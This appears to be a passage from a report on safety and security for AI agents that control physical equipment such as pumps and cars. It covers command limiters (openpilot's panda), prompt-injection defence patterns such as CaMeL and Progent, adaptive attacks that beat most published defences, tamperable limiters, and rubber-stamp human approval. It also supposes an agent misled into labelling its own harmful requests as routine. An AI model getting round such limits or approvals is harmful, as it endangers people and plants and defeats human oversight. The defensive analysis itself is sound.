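An agent can also give a wrong command when nobody is trying to mislead it. Without any attack, the systems that Liu and colleagues tested completed between 25% and 70% of their tasks, depending on the model and the environment. The single robot in the study by Nagaraja and colleagues succeeded 70%, 40% and 20% of the time on its three tasks. When it failed, it had typically run out of time, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. These were also research systems in simulators. But a planner that often fails to put food in a fridge will sometimes take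 a wrong action rather than just leave the task unfinished.

Unusual requests can cause trouble even when they contain no hidden instructions. The 2026 essay on Schneier on Security repeats a story about an AI system at the restaurant chain Taco Bell that crashed when a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. A human employee would have laughed at the order, but the system could not recognize that it was abnormal.

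Engineers traditionally separate safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with attacks. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two converge once software moves physical things. An attacker's laser pulse or a chance reflection can make a laser sensor miss an obstacle, and the robot hits the obstacle either way. They also warn that an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a dangerous movement, so a filter that looks only for harmful language will miss it.

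CAN's designers planned thoroughly for accidents but not at all for attackers. Thinking about AI agents only in terms of prompt injection risks the opposite mistake. Suppose the technician asks the agent to slow the pump *by* 10% and the agent slows it *to* 10%. The tool server, the gateway and the PLC would receive the same command, with the same valid credentials, that a hostile line in the log might have produced. Even a perfect defence against injection would let the command through, but a minimum speed for the pump could stop it.

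## Limits enforced outside the model

A minimum pump speed is a simple *command limiter*, meaning fixed, non-AI software or hardware that blocks or clips commands outside set bounds. Some car owners already rely on one when they let a neural network drive.

### How openpilot limits its neural network

openpilot is open-source driver assistance software from the company Comma. It keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. The owner adds a small computer to a production car, and a neural network on that computer works out how the car should move. The software then sends CAN frames like those of the car's own lane-keeping and cruise-control systems.

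openpilot depends on the same gap in CAN as the attack on the Jeep, except that here the owner wants the extra frames. In a car that protects its steering messages with SecOC, openpilot would need a key.

Comma's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes the panda, a separate board with its own microcontroller that the frames pass through first. When the panda powers up, it sends nothing on the CAN buses. After openpilot selects the rules for the particular car, the panda still blocks control messages until the driver turns on cruise control. It blocks them again as soon as the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake.

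While openpilot is in control, the panda also bounds steering and acceleration. The documentation page *Safety* takes these bounds from two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. It gives the sideways limit as 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a shift of 1 metre. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so:

acceleration = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

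That is about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side, so at this rate it would reach the line after about 0.8 seconds. That gives an attentive driver just enough time to start correcting the mistake. The car would move 4 metres sideways in 1.8 seconds, so a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds could end up in the next lane.

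Comma also tells developers to use only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance and to stay within the original system's limits, so the car's own plausibility checks still apply. Miller and Valasek, by contrast, used parking commands to turn the wheel at speed.

### The claim that safety does not depend on the network

According to the blog post, none of openpilot's functional safety (protection against physical harm from a system's faults) depends on the neural network or anything else that runs on the same computer. Comma invites users to change the model, the tuning and the user interface, as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

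The claim is plausible for what the panda controls. Even if the network produced random numbers, it could not steer harder than the limit or keep control after the driver braked. Engineers can test a few rules like these much more thoroughly than they can test a neural network on every possible road.

But the driver also has to be watching, and the panda can't ensure that. openpilot uses a camera to detect distraction, and the monitoring code is part of openpilot's main software. If it fails to detect that the driver has fallen asleep, the 0.9 seconds give very little protection. According to the documentation, driver alertness is "necessary, but not sufficient".

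The blog post states the other condition explicitly: "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option". At level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while a human supervises constantly. If the panda blocks every frame, that person can still steer and brake.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Suppose instead that a driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 28 metres per second, through a bend with a radius of 500 metres. Its limiter detects a fault and blocks all commands, and the wheels straighten. The car's distance from its proper path is roughly the square of the distance travelled, divided by twice the radius:

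After 1 second: 28² / 1,000 ≈ 0.8 metres

After 2 seconds: 56² / 1,000 ≈ 3.1 metres

A car with nobody to take the wheel needs a second controller that can follow the road and stop the car, with sensors and power that still work after the first controller fails.

The bounds would also have to be wider for a driverless car. openpilot can be limited to gentle braking because the driver can brake harder. A driverless car must be able to make an emergency stop by itself, so its limiter must allow full braking. A false command could then cause an emergency stop on an empty motorway, and the limiter would not block it.

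In a chemical plant, even "doing nothing" is ambiguous. Suppose a tank holds a reaction that gives off heat, with one valve for raw material and another for cooling water. If the limiter rejects a command, it could close both valves, leave them where they are or cut their power. Closing the raw material valve slows the reaction, but closing the cooling valve could make the tank overheat. If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute without cooling and the tank is 30°C below its limit, the staff have 15 minutes before it reaches the limit.

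Engineers therefore have to choose a safe position for each valve, and sometimes a sequence of actions for the whole plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that each sector has its own safety states and procedures. It tells operators to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control.

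### Dropping privileges after reading

A limiter on the machine restricts the size of a command. Other defences restrict which commands an agent can give, depending on what it has read. David C, who calls language models inherently confusable, recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule comes from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

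If a contractor is allowed to write in a pump's maintenance log but not to change the pump's speed, an agent that has read the contractor's entry is not allowed to change the speed either. The contractor can still mislead the agent, but doing so won't give the contractor control of the speed.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Under Biba's rules, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the trust level of that data and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

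But the technician may want the agent to read the log so that it can set the pump. Under this rule, the agent could only recommend a speed and leave the technician to order it. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for these defences to be tasks in which outside text has to lead to an action.

### Planning before reading

Another approach lets the agent act but has it decide what to do before it sees any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that hostile text has less influence on its actions. The table applies them to the pump.

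| Pattern | How the agent would work | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the log, but the agent can't use the log either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the log | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each log entry and may return only a yes, a no or a number | Falsify the answer for that entry |
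| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, while another without tools reads the log | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any software opens the log | Change the values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Put hostile text in the log, since this pattern protects only against hostile requests |

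In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system of the fifth kind. Suppose the technician asks the agent to set pump 3 to the speed in the latest service notice. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notice, has a second model extract the speed, and sends that speed to pump 3. If the notice also contains an instruction to turn off an alarm, that instruction has no effect because the program has no step for it.

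The notice can still supply a dangerous speed. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before a tool call, so the plant could require approval for any speed that comes from outside text. The person approving it then has to know what speed is reasonable.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes judging such designs by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. This isolates the harm caused by obeying such instructions. The reference agent could presumably still rely on a false pressure reading, so an agent could match it and still overheat a boiler.

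### How much protection, and at what cost

Developers can also give the agent narrower tools. A tool that can only slow pump 3 by up to 10% is much safer than one that can write any value to any controller. Progent, a system that Narisetty and colleagues tested, enforces such limits by checking each tool call and its values against a set of rules.

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office tasks and 629 attack cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

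Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Type of work | Successful attacks: without → with Progent | Completed tasks: without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% → 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

With Progent, the agents completed 40% fewer tasks on average and made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The banking agent completed as many tasks as before, but the email agent completed only half as many, even though no attack had succeeded against it without Progent. A plant should therefore measure the change in both completed tasks and model calls on its own work.

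These results would mean little if attackers could adapt. Narisetty and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defences, many of which train a model to ignore attacks or try to detect them. The original tests of most of these defences found almost no successful attacks, but attackers who knew how the defences worked beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues tried something similar on Progent, which uses a language model to write its rules. Their attack described the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorized. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less than the ordinary attack, perhaps because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because it comes from a company that builds security tools for agents and covers only one attack on one weak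 model.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) reports that attackers can defeat most tested defences, except CaMeL's strict policy, by forging the descriptive data inside untrusted text. It adds a check that the target of each action comes from the user's request or from structured records. With this check, a log entry could not redirect the pump agent's command from pump 3 to pump 7. AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, showed that defences such as Progent and CaMeL can also block legitimate work.

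None of these tests involved a machine. The percentages are useful for comparing defences, but they can't show how often an attack on a plant would succeed.

Logging may reveal an attack before it succeeds, though it doesn't stop a command. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

### What the allied agencies advise

Government agencies have published two sets of guidance that apply to such agents. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, released the first on 3 December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the second, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with partners from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

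| Question | Operational technology (December 2025) | AI agents (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What may the AI decide? | Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| How does it identify itself? | Logs should show the AI under an identity separate from people and other machines | Each agent has its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and commands carry signatures |
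| When does a human approve? | Operators should limit the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop | Before high-impact actions, and designers or operators, not the agent, decide which ones those are |
| What happens if it fails? | Conventional automation or manual control takes over | An uncertain agent stops and asks a human |

The December guidance bases its warning about safety decisions on reliability, because a language model can produce a plausible but false answer and operators may act on it. The agencies also say that language models are typically used on a company's business networks, while simpler predictive models are used closer to the equipment. They prefer that plants send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network.

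Taken literally, the May guidance rules out many of the agents in this area, because slowing a pump in a water plant is not a low-risk task. The December guidance is less restrictive and allows AI to control equipment under human supervision. Both are advisory, and the December document states that any action under it is voluntary.

The advice on identity would let the gateway in the pump example distinguish between agents, but not between technicians who share an agent. The May guidance also recommends that agents prove they are running unmodified code. Prompt injection changes what an agent reads, not its code, so a misled agent would pass this check too.

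The agencies suggest separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles for agents that read and agents that act. This resembles the dual-model pattern, and it has the same weakness if the Reader can send free text to the Actuator. The advice to stop when uncertain suits agents that do office work, but an agent that controls cooling water needs a fallback that keeps the water flowing.

### Harmful commands within the limits

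A command can be within a limiter's bounds and still cause an accident. If openpilot steers towards oncoming traffic at the permitted rate, the panda does not block the command. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only actions the agent is permitted to take, but they name this as their next experiment.

Small steps can also add up. If the limiter lets the agent slow the pump by 10% of its current speed at a time, seven commands leave the pump at 48% of its original speed. The limiter therefore has to check each command, track the total change over time, and enforce a minimum speed.

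Even then, the right limit can depend on the situation. Slowing a cooling pump may be harmless on a cold night but dangerous on a hot afternoon. The limiter could check the temperature before accepting the command, as long as the reading comes from a sensor the agent can't overwrite. Feng and colleagues recommend similar checks on a robot's planned actions, and again while it moves.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to improve the limits, not remove them. A limit caps the size of an error, so engineers can calculate the worst case. If that worst case is still unacceptable, the agent shouldn't control the actuator, however rarely it makes mistakes.

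### People who approve by habit

Human approval could catch a harmful command that stays within the bounds, but only if people consider each request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker could disguise a harmful command as a harmless one.

If the agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the technician sees a harmful request about every five days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. At 20 seconds each, the reviews take over an hour a day. By the end of the first week, the technician would probably no longer be reading carefully.

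If the plant asks for approval only for unusual changes, perhaps four a day, the technician can spend several minutes on each. Harmful requests that look ordinary then get no human review, so the automatic limits have to deal with them. It therefore matters who sets the threshold, since an agent that could classify its own requests as routine might do so because of a sentence in the log.

The technician also needs information that the agent did not write. A request to run the pump at 45% is easier to judge when it appears with the current speed, the source of the new figure and an independent pressure reading. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, including their own senses. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand.

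A person can't approve each command when commands follow each other within milliseconds. An openpilot driver approves the system once, by turning on cruise control, and can end its control at any time by braking. This works because the driver can see the road and the bounds leave some time to react. CISA cautions that in a plant, a problem may escalate before the operators notice it.

### Limiters that an attacker can rewrite

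A limiter is useless if the attacker can replace its software, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep's gateway chip.

Narisetty and colleagues cite three requirements that J. P. Anderson set out in 1972 for any component that enforces a security policy. Every request must go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify.

The panda's rules are short and separate from the neural network. openpilot's frames have to pass through the panda, but other nodes can still send forged frames on the bus. Similarly, an agent can bypass a limiter in front of a factory controller if it can also reach the controller through a maintenance connection.

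Protection against tampering is harder to judge. The panda's released firmware leaves out the mode that lets all messages through, but users can build and install their own firmware. Comma requires developers who change the safety code to keep the full set of tests, pass them all, and not use the openpilot name. It can ban developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers. These measures may discourage careless developers, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants to cause a crash.

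For an agent that controls dangerous equipment, the limiter should accept only firmware signed by its maker. It would be safer still if the agent's computer couldn't send the limiter updates, for example because a technician has to turn a switch on the device first. The limits need the same protection, because an attacker doesn't need new firmware if the agent can change the pump's minimum speed through an ordinary settings tool.
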